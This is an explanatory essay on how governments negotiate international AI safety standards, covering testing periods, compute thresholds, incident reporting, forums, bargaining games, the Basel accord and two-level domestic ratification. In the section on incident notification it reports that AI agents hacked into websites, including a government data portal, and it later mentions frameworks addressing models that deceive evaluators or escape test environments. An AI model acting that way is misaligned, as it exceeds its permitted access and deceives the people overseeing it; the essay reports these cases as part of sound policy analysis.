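# Negotiating international AI safety standards: bargaining positions, disclosure and domestic pressure

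## What is being negotiated, by whom and where

An international AI safety standard is a shared rule, voluntary or binding, on how developers test AI systems, report on them or keep them under control. Most of the bargaining concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China.

Governments have reason to want common rules because a model released in one country can do damage in another. But they also have reasons to hold back, since testing delays products, disclosure reveals information about them, and a government that slows its own companies may let foreign companies take the lead.

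### From principle to treaty

Standards differ first in how strictly they bind. The least binding kind is a statement of principle. When the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Evian in France in June 2026, they agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models (quoted in Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). It would be hard to show that anyone had broken this commitment, because the quoted words don't specify which data or whose evaluations.

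Company pledges are more specific, but a single company writes each one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reposted from the Forbes website, describes a framework from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Under this framework, G42 scrutinises a model more closely as the model's capabilities cross defined thresholds. G42 set these thresholds itself and can change them.

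A technical specification defines a measurement or a procedure. It is usually not binding until a law or a contract refers to it. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, has a framework with a separate tier for advanced systems, which starts near a stated amount of computing power.

Laws are binding within their territory, and treaties are binding between states. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and events involving loss of control. The one existing AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set a testing period. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in The Straits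 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that he thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

These forms mix in practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is meant to show AI companies how they can meet legal duties on transparency, safety and security. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, calls the code highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Negotiators are therefore choosing a rule's form as well as its content, and a government that would refuse a rule as law may accept the same wording as a pledge.

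### The matters on the table

The GCSP article makes the optimistic case that governments with little else in common now worry about the same four things: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists seeking biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation of the public, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. The article promotes a report by a think tank, the Strategic Foresight Group, and takes its facts second-hand. It is decent evidence of what officials worry about, but much weaker evidence of what they would sign. Judging that requires looking at the five matters actually under discussion.

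Testing before release has the most support. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before their public release. The scheme centres on cybersecurity, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia have a framework that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices" on such testing, which would fall well short of adopting the same practices.

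Any testing rule needs a capability threshold to determine which models it covers. Training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), is the usual proxy for capability. South Korea's AI Framework Act and its decree combine compute with capability and social impact, with roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs as a reference point. TC260's advanced tier starts near the same figure, and two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill in June with a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group would use a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs, together with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

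The GCSP article calls all this a "rough consensus", which slightly overstates the agreement. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of the Korean figure, and that difference can decide whether a company's main model is covered. Compute also measures effort rather than danger. As algorithms improve, developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. The Strategic Foresight Group accepts this and wants regular reviews, which would mean renegotiating the threshold each time.

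Another issue is who tests the models. Chatham House finds that little outside evaluation, meaning testing by a body that did not build the model, happens beyond a handful of government institutes. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The level of access also varies. An evaluator can learn something about a finished model's behaviour by sending it questions, but inspecting the weights and the training process exposes the product itself, which a government may regard as a national secret.

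Incident notification is an arrangement by which one party promptly tells another of a serious AI failure or attack. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to notify their own government, within about 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Governments can also notify each other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher AFP quotes in The Straits Times, sees a need for this because it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI had by then acknowledged that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

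Human control of military decisions is the fifth matter and the one with the least on paper. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent afterwards told CNBC, in remarks that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, that the two had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI.)

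### The parties

The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so according to Chatham House it has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement. Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The US government objects to rules that others help write, but it is willing to intervene on its own. On 12 June 2026, according to Bitter, it ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice.

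China's position is similar. It has its own testing and reporting frameworks, but Chatham House judges that it cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House concludes from the two refusals that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for now and that the rivalry has brought global talks "to a standstill". The claim of a standstill looks too strong after September 2026, when the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The conclusion about enforceable agreements still holds, because neither government has to concede what it had refused in order to take part in a dialogue or an incident channel.

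The EU has some of the most demanding AI rules in the world but few frontier AI companies. Critics say it regulates without any "skin in the game". Its member states also disagree among themselves, and France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the large models on which other products run. Chatham House sees no sign yet of the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU rules because their companies want to sell in Europe.

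Middle powers, a loose label for countries such as South Korea, India, Brazil and the UAE, mostly want access. Many depend on models and chips from the two leaders, and Chatham House thinks the fear of losing them has weakened support for strict governance. The June suspension, when one government's order cut off models worldwide, showed these countries and the other G7 members the risk of that dependence. At Evian a few days later, President Macron said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to leading American models, and reports followed of a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme. If access is what these countries most need, the United States could ask them to agree to its preferred safety terms in return.

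AI companies are parties in their own right because they have the models and most of the knowledge about them. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023. According to Chatham House, major laboratories spend more than that in a week. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the G7 leaders at Evian, and the Policy Center for the New South describes the companies there as "quasi-diplomatic players". Companies also have commercial reasons to resist transparency and verification, the terms a strict standard would need most.

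### The forums

These parties meet in several places, and no single forum has the right members, the right subject and the power to bind.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | A bilateral understanding and a direct channel for incidents |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states, with companies and civil society | A summary by the co-chairs, beside a yearly scientific report |
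| AI summit series (from Bletchley Park, 2023) | Governments and companies that the host invites | A declaration that each government may sign or decline |
| G7 | Seven advanced economies and the EU | Leaders' statements and tasks for ministers |
| G20 | Large economies, including the US and China | A leaders' declaration by consensus |
| Standards bodies | Mostly engineers and companies | Technical specifications that laws and contracts can adopt |
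| National AI institutes | Government scientists | Test results and testing methods |

The UN Global Dialogue has by far the widest attendance, but its powers are limited. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it meets for at most two days a year and the two co-chairs draft the closing summary, so no government has to endorse anything. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the four themes on the published programme (United Nations, 2026). UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs found: AI's promise weighed against its risks, the gaps in countries'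 capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include testing periods, thresholds or incident notification. The second session, in New York in May 2027, could produce a text agreed by governments, because its co-chairs must consult them on "common understandings" about priorities.

The scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue may matter more. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. Chatham House argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of the risks, and a panel that does not prescribe policy is at least well placed to provide one.

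The UN General Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. It addressed military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. A frontier model can serve both civilian and military purposes, but diplomats who want to discuss the two together have to do so in another forum.

The G7 is smaller and quicker, and it usually assigns further work to officials. Its *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and asks a cyber expert group to identify best practices for frontier models. China, which together with the United States builds most of the models, is not a member, so the G7 still has to persuade it to accept whatever the group agrees. The G20 includes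 China, but its host shapes the agenda. The 2026 host, the United States, cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and placed AI under innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

Most standards bodies do not represent governments. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that companies can agree where hostile states cannot, because a common specification opens markets to all of them. She also argues that standards bodies benefit from leaving values out of the discussion. Her example is the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Her argument is probably right about specifications that help every company sell, but it is less convincing for a rule that delays a product by a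 month, because a company that does not adopt it gains on those that comply.

### Bottom line and agreement zone

Suppose two states are negotiating how many days of testing a developer must complete before releasing a frontier model. State A has few frontier companies and worries about models from abroad, so it wants a long testing period. It would rather protect itself without an agreement than accept fewer than 20 days. State B hosts the companies, regards every day of testing as lost time, and will accept at most 45 days.

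Each state's limit, which the bargaining literature calls its reservation point, is the worst deal it would accept rather than have no agreement. The agreement zone is the range of terms that every party prefers to no agreement. Here it runs from 20 to 45 days, and an even split gives (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5 days.

Inside the zone, one state's gain is the other's loss. At *x* days, A does *x* − 20 days better than its bottom line and B does 45 − *x* days better, so the two gains always add up to 25. At 32.5 days, each state gains 12.5. But both would also prefer 22 days or 44 days to no agreement, so they can disagree about the length of the testing period even though each wants a deal. If A's bottom line were 50 days instead of 20, the zone would be empty, and no wording could produce a testing period that both preferred to no agreement.

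A party's bottom line depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail. B might accept more than 45 days after a bad accident with an untested model, or only a shorter period if it believed its rival was about to overtake it.

Real bottom lines are rarely this simple. China's refusal to let outsiders inspect model weights is a bottom line without a number. If another state insists on that inspection, the agreement zone on outside evaluation is empty. The zone on incident notification may still be wide, because a government can report an accident without letting outsiders into its laboratories. That fits what Washington and Beijing agreed in September. The 30 days in Trump's executive order are the maximum for developers under a voluntary scheme. Although the figure falls between 20 and 45, it is weak evidence of how many mandatory days the United States would accept from a foreign negotiator.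 The order's rejection of mandatory licensing suggests that the United States may accept none.

The example also gives both states' bottom lines, which would normally be private. State B would want to know that A would settle for 20, and A has strong reason not to reveal it.

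## Why states that want a common standard disagree about which one

Two governments that both prefer a common safety standard to none can still end up without one, either because they never agree on which standard to adopt or because they agree and then abandon it, each expecting the other to cheat. Closer inspection deters cheating, but it does not help governments that cannot agree on what to inspect for. Game theorists therefore model the two problems as separate games.

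### Choosing a standard and keeping to it

Choosing a common standard is a "battle of the sexes" game, named after a textbook couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Suppose that states A and B each have a template for testing frontier models, and that keeping separate templates is worth no more to either than having no agreement. A common template is worth 3 a year to the state that wrote it and 2 a year to the other. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

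| | B adopts A's template | B adopts B's template |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts A's template** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts B's template** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use A's template, B has no reason to leave it. B would rather they both used its own, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. The difficulty comes before they settle on a template, when each state insists on its own in the hope that the other will give way, and both get nothing until one does.

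Cheating on a shared standard is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states have adopted A's template, which requires a month of testing that a government could quietly let its own companies skip. If one state cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 4 that year because its companies gain a head start, and the other state loses 1.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 2 | −1, 4 |
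| **A cheats** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better that year by cheating, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B complies, and 0 instead of −1 if B cheats. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 0, although each would have preferred that both comply and get 3.

A common format for incident reports is close to a battle of the sexes, since a government gains little by secretly using a different format. A delay before release is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how AI models behave in such games, similarly matches standard-setting with coordination games, including the battle of the sexes, and races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma. But the 604 strategic risks in the benchmark fitted an average of about three games each. That number is rough, because an AI model sorted the risks under deliberately inclusive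 instructions, but it is still a reason to doubt that a single game can describe a whole field like AI safety.

### Who gets the standard it prefers

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that scholars had paid too much attention to cheating and not enough to how states choose among possible agreements. He studied the international rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). He found that states in these fields mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of agreements from which one party can gain only if another loses. In the first table, both common templates lie on the frontier, and the two outcomes worth 0, 0 fall short of it. Better information can help states reach the frontier, but it does not determine which point on it they should choose.

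Krasner argued that power decides the outcome. No common regime formed for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was unequal and states did not agree on basic principles. States did create regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could decide alone how the benefits were shared, and they changed the rules as power shifted. Frontier AI looks more like remote sensing than the radio spectrum, because a government can let its companies train a model without other states' cooperation. A radio station, by contrast, needs stations in neighbouring countries to stay off its frequency.

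In *Setting International Standards*, a study of product standards, Mattli and Büthe (2003) start from the battle of the sexes game but give a different account of who wins. According to Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers*, two private organisations account for 85 per cent of international product standards. These are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies.

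Mattli and Büthe argue that a country's influence over international standards depends on how well its domestic system fits the international one. Firms that work through one national body hear early about a coming proposal and can send an agreed position, so they become first movers and shape the draft. Where many domestic bodies compete, firms hear late, arrive divided and then pay to switch to the new standard. Mattli and Büthe surveyed firms in several countries and interviewed standards experts. They found that the American system differed much more from the European ones than the European ones did from each other, and they regard the resulting advantage as largely an accident of history. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they describe standard-setting as a political process that experts conduct in technical language, and they deny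 that a state's economic power gives it influence over that process.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of decision. A firm that loses a vote on a product standard can retool and keep selling, whereas a government that dislikes a rule on its most advanced models can refuse to join. Organisation probably matters most for decisions about vocabulary, test methods and report formats, while power probably matters most for decisions about the threshold and access to the laboratory.

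### Why patience helps and hurts

Fearon's main objection to debates over whether bargaining or enforcement is the more common problem, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), is that most agreements involve both. States first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. Earlier theorists had argued that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain cooperation, because each can punish cheating later. Fearon agrees, but adds that the same expectation gives each state a reason to hold out for better terms.

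The numbers in the tables show why. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives next year. A patient government has a *d* close to 1. A payoff of 2 every year, starting now, is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*).

The less favoured state gets 2 a year. If it cheats, it gets 4 once and then 0 every year after, because the other state stops cooperating. It therefore keeps the deal if 2/(1 − *d*) is at least 4, or *d* is at least 1/2. The favoured state gets 3 a year and keeps the deal if *d* is at least 1/4. The state that gets less from a lopsided agreement is thus the one most likely to break it, and Fearon's model gives the same result for states of equal power.

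Suppose the less favoured state has not yet signed and is sure it could get the better terms by refusing for a year. It would give up this year's 2 and receive 3 every year starting next year, which is worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Signing now is worth 2/(1 − *d*), so refusing is better when *d* exceeds 2/3.

| Discount factor | Accept and comply | Accept and cheat | Hold out for a year | Best choice |
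|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 4 | 2 | Cheat |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Comply |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 27 | Hold out |

The states reach a prompt and lasting agreement only in the middle row. In the top row, the other state can foresee the cheating, so it has little reason to bargain seriously. In the bottom row, the deal would last for decades, so the states have good reason to bargain hard over its terms.

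Certainty does a lot of work in this example. If the state has only an even chance of the better terms and otherwise accepts the old ones a year late, it can expect 2.5 a year, and holding out pays only when *d* exceeds 0.8. The other state can also hold out. Fearon models the contest as a war of attrition, in which both sides pay for the delay until one concedes. When the states don't settle at once, the expected delay in years is

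*T* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* and *y* are the two possible deals on a scale from 0 to 1, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are each state's yearly cost of having no agreement, and *r* is the yearly discount rate, which is low for patient states. In Fearon's example, the deals are 1 and 0, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and *r* is 10 per cent. The expected delay is 1/(0.1 × 10), or one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. If *r* falls to 5 per cent, the expected delay doubles. These figures are for the slowest outcome that the model allows.

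When neither side knows how much the other loses from delay, the state that loses less holds out longer and tends to win. Fearon sees this reasoning in a June 1955 memo by US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Trade negotiators similarly held out in the Kennedy Round, making their main concessions in May 1967, shortly before the US president's authority to negotiate expired.

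One weakness of the model, which Fearon discusses himself, is that it allows only two possible deals. In the standard models where states can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs, they agree immediately, however patient they are. When states are uncertain about each other's payoffs, some models produce long delays and others do not. For AI, this suggests that the length of a testing period, on which negotiators can meet in the middle, should cause less trouble than whether an outsider may enter a laboratory at all.

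A government's patience is also hard to measure. Fearon uses the time an agreement is likely to last as a rough substitute. Disputes over borders, where a settlement is likely to last, can drag on for decades, while central banks often agree quickly to support a currency for a few weeks. AI standards could resemble either case. A compute threshold may be out of date within a few years, which gives governments less reason to hold out for the one they prefer. But a government that expects the first standard to become the basis of all later ones has a strong reason to hold out. The regular reviews that the Strategic Foresight Group wants would lower the stakes of each round.

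Fearon also warns that when states doubt they could enforce any deal, they may sign something vague or not bargain at all. A friendly negotiation with no dispute over terms may therefore mean that nobody expects the terms to bind.

### The Basel accord on bank capital

In the 1980s, bank supervisors faced the same choice between national rules, in their case rules on capital. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, count capital rules among the standards that serve as instruments of governance. More capital makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive, so a bank under lax rules can undercut one under strict rules.

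The pressure began in Congress, which passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 after several Latin American countries failed to service their debts in 1982. The Act required American regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks. American banks did not want to bear the cost alone, especially when competing with Japanese banks, which captured over a third of international lending during the 1980s.

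A committee of supervisors from the main financial countries was already meeting in Basel, Switzerland, but the Americans reached a deal with the British first. The Bank of England's notice of 8 January, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), announced proposals for a common measure after three months of talks in Washington and London. According to Simmons's *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), the two countries agreed on one definition of capital and on a formula that required more capital against riskier assets, including commitments that banks kept off their balance sheets.

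Now the other countries had to respond to a standard that the two largest financial centres had already chosen. By some accounts, Simmons writes, Japan, Germany and France accepted it with minor changes because they feared that their banks would otherwise fall short of the rules in New York and London. Central bankers from the G10, a group of large financial countries, adopted the guidelines in December 1987. The accord followed in 1988 and required capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. (The BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.)

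Joining the accord was much harder for some countries than for others. The historical study *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* shows that British banks already met the 8 per cent capital requirement. It also suited Britain that the accord counted as capital some subordinated debt, which a failing bank repays only after its other creditors. Japanese banks had more ground to make up, but the definition of capital helped them too, because it included 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on banks' shareholdings, and Japanese banks had large gains. Governments had pursued their national interests by arguing over what counted as capital.

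Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, take the harshest view of the accord. They argue that American politicians proposed an international rule to solve a problem at home and meant it to move income from Japanese banks to American ones. On their account, the accord brought no joint gains, and the other states agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to remove the status quo as an option.

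In the terms of the earlier example, the United States and Britain lowered the payoff from staying outside. If the less favoured state's payoff from a year without agreement is −1 instead of 0, it holds out only when *d* exceeds 3/4, up from 2/3. It will also accept terms that leave it worse off than it was at the start if exclusion would be even worse, so a state's signature is poor evidence that it gained from the agreement.

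Simmons attributes the standard's spread more to market pressure than to threats. Once the main centres had a clear standard, a bank that did not meet it looked risky to the banks it dealt with. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that banks elsewhere risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions" if their countries did not follow. Many countries outside the G10 adopted the standard without being obliged to, and according to the BIS history it came into force in virtually all countries with active international banks.

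There was also an argument that the accord would benefit everyone, because banks lend heavily to one another and one weak bank can bring down others abroad. The accord's two stated aims, quoted in a critical study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, were a sounder banking system and less "competitive inequality" between banks. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, described the framework in much the same way. The Cato study expresses doubt that the accord achieved either aim.

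Voluntary adoption does not settle this dispute, because copying a rule may be the best response to a situation that others have changed. Simmons also accepts this, writing that smaller centres may have preferred no American innovation at all. Her claim about American motives fits the order of events well, but the claim that there were no joint gains is harder to accept, since it implies that a safer banking system was worth little to Japan, whose banks were among the largest lenders in it.

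The Basel route would work for AI only where the market rewards compliance. Banks wanted others to see that they met the standard. Buyers of AI, especially those who run a hospital or a power grid, may prefer a model that has passed a security test, but they have no such reason to prefer one whose developer trained it more slowly. Slower training resembles the cases Simmons describes in which one country's restraint makes it more profitable for others to do the opposite. She expects common rules in those cases only if the dominant country applies political pressure.

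### Three templates for frontier models

The EU, the United States and China have each begun to write their own rules, which give negotiators a starting point. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. This is the most demanding American idea, but it is not law, so any comparison needs to list it separately from the American rules.

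| Template | Who gets access | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which may appoint independent experts | From the point where a model meets the compute threshold, and after release | Binding, with fines |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| Amodei's proposal | An independent evaluator inside the company | Throughout development | None so far |
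| Chinese rules | Government regulators | Before and after a public launch | Binding for public services; guidance on frontier risks |

The EU's template has the broadest legal force. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to the model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

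Chinese law uses a different test. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that a company's duties depend mainly on whether it offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it must complete some security assessments and filings before launch, and it has continuing duties on content, labelling and user protection afterwards. Regulators can also inspect the training data and the algorithms. A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from the standards committee TC260, covers the dangers that most worry frontier researchers, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to enter a laboratory.

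Under Amodei's proposal, an evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model is still in development, and checkpoints would apply when the model showed particular dangerous capabilities. The proposal would cover a model that a company uses internally and never releases, which a rule about public services may miss. Zhao points to a similar gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because publishing the weights may not clearly count as providing a service.

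The United States would find the European template easier to adopt than the Chinese one. The European template would require less engineering work than it appears to, because American companies that sell in Europe already have to meet the AI Act. But Washington would give up some control, because it would have to turn a voluntary scheme into law and accept penalties for its own industry. The Chinese template would require companies to file with a regulator before launch, which comes close to the licensing that the June order rules out, and American constitutional law would not allow much of China's control over content.

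The EU's own industry would save little if the EU adopted the American order, and the EU would lose its power to demand information from foreign developers. It has no good substitute for that power because it has so few laboratories of its own.

The European template is probably the easiest for China to adopt at home. Both systems give a public regulator access and impose conditions on what reaches users, so Beijing would mainly have to turn some of TC260's guidance into binding duties. A common standard that brought in foreign inspectors would be much harder to accept, since China has refused to let them near its model weights (a later section covers verification). The hardest version to accept would be an embedded evaluator who answered to a foreign or international body. The proposal in Amodei's essay would also be harder for China to accept because, as Zhao notes, it combines slower development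 with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing will probably judge the safety proposal partly by its effect on the AI race.

Zhao considers incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups the most practical places to start because neither government has to adopt the other's template first.

### The technical standards bodies

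Engineers have made more progress than diplomats, mostly on less contentious matters. A joint committee of ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. A company can obtain a certificate under it. The standard does not set a level of capability at which a developer must stop, so a company could meet it and still release a dangerous model.

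Standards work has more legal weight in Europe. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. In October 2025 they released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment and adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. These standards cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, and not frontier models as such. For frontier models, the voluntary code of practice serves the purpose that a standard otherwise would.

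China's TC260 is now working on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to Zhao, in July 2026 the committee published a practice guide on using agents securely, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on developing them securely. Neither is a mandatory national standard.

Mattli and Büthe's theory suggests that Europe should do well in negotiating AI safety standards, because an agreement has linked ISO and CEN since 1991 and European countries are used to sending one position through one national body. But the theory is based on industries where many firms understood the product. A few American and Chinese companies hold most of the knowledge about testing frontier models, and even a well-organised European committee needs them to explain what a useful test would be.

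## Domestic approval and public pressure

A government that negotiates an AI standard abroad also has to get it accepted at home. Legislators may have to vote for it, officials who never attended the talks have to enforce it, and companies have to follow it. Most negotiators have to respect the bottom line of whoever approves the deal as well as their own. The earlier testing-days example simplified this by giving states A and B a single bottom line each, as if one person decided for each country.

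### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each country decides whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratify" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the deal, such as a Senate vote or a trade union's choice to cooperate with an austerity programme.

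A country's win-set is the set of international (Level I) agreements that would pass a yes-or-no vote at home (Level II). Amending a deal reopens the talks, so legislators have to compare it with no agreement rather than with the deal they would have written themselves.

In the example, A's government would accept 20 days of testing or more and B's would accept 45 or fewer, so an even split gave 32.5 days. If A's legislature will approve only 35 days or more, the agreement zone shrinks to between 35 and 45 days, and an even split gives (35 + 45) / 2 = 40. A's government gets 7.5 extra days because its legislature demands more than it does, and B's margin below its 45-day limit falls from 12.5 days to 5. But if B's legislature also refuses anything above 30 days, no deal is possible, even though both governments would still accept 32.5.

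A negotiator who needs domestic approval can get better terms, provided that this constraint leaves some room for a deal. When American officials negotiated the return of the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The other side may not believe such a warning, since every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate the trouble at home. Putnam advises negotiators to convince the other side that the deal on the table will certainly pass and that a slightly worse one will not. Before an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter sent a leading senator to Germany to explain that the president could not free American oil prices at once but could do it by 1981.

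The need for domestic approval also makes a partner wonder whether the negotiator can deliver. Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it gains by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection happens when a government wants to keep its promise but cannot get the deal approved. Inspections help against voluntary defection but not involuntary defection.

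The risk of involuntary defection by one state makes a deal worth less to the other. Suppose A thinks B's legislature is as likely to reject a deal as to approve it, and that rejection leaves both states with no agreement. A certain deal at 32.5 days is worth 12.5 to A, but an even chance of it is worth only 6.25. To make up the difference, A would need 45 days, because 0.5 × (45 − 20) = 12.5. A 45-day deal would leave B with no gain, and B's legislature would be even less likely to approve it than a deal at 32.5 days.

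A win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, grows when people expect to suffer without an agreement. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets, sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Requiring a two-thirds vote for ratification shrinks a win-set, while strong party discipline enlarges it. Leaders can also buy votes, as Carter did for the Panama treaty by offering public works projects. Putnam thinks publicity often shrinks the win-set by drawing in people who would lose little if the talks failed.

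Disagreement at home can give a negotiator more options. Putnam gives an example that applies equally well to AI. Suppose 45 per cent of legislators would accept only a strict standard, another 45 per cent only a light one, and the last 10 per cent either. Each standard would then pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator could agree to whichever the other country will accept. If 90 per cent would accept only the strict standard, the light one would fail.

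### SALT II and the Kennedy Round

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in Vienna in June 1979. It capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with the cap later falling to 2,250. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed it in November by only 9 votes to 6, a poor sign for a treaty that needed two-thirds of the full Senate. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

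The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stalled SALT II in the Senate, although the invasion had nothing to do with missiles. A treaty that needs 67 Senate votes is vulnerable to anything that sours relations while senators are deciding, and a crisis over Taiwan or a spy scandal could stall a US–China agreement on AI in the same way. Unratified terms can still last for years if neither side wants to be the first to break them. Both governments said they would respect SALT II's limits, and they largely did until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them.

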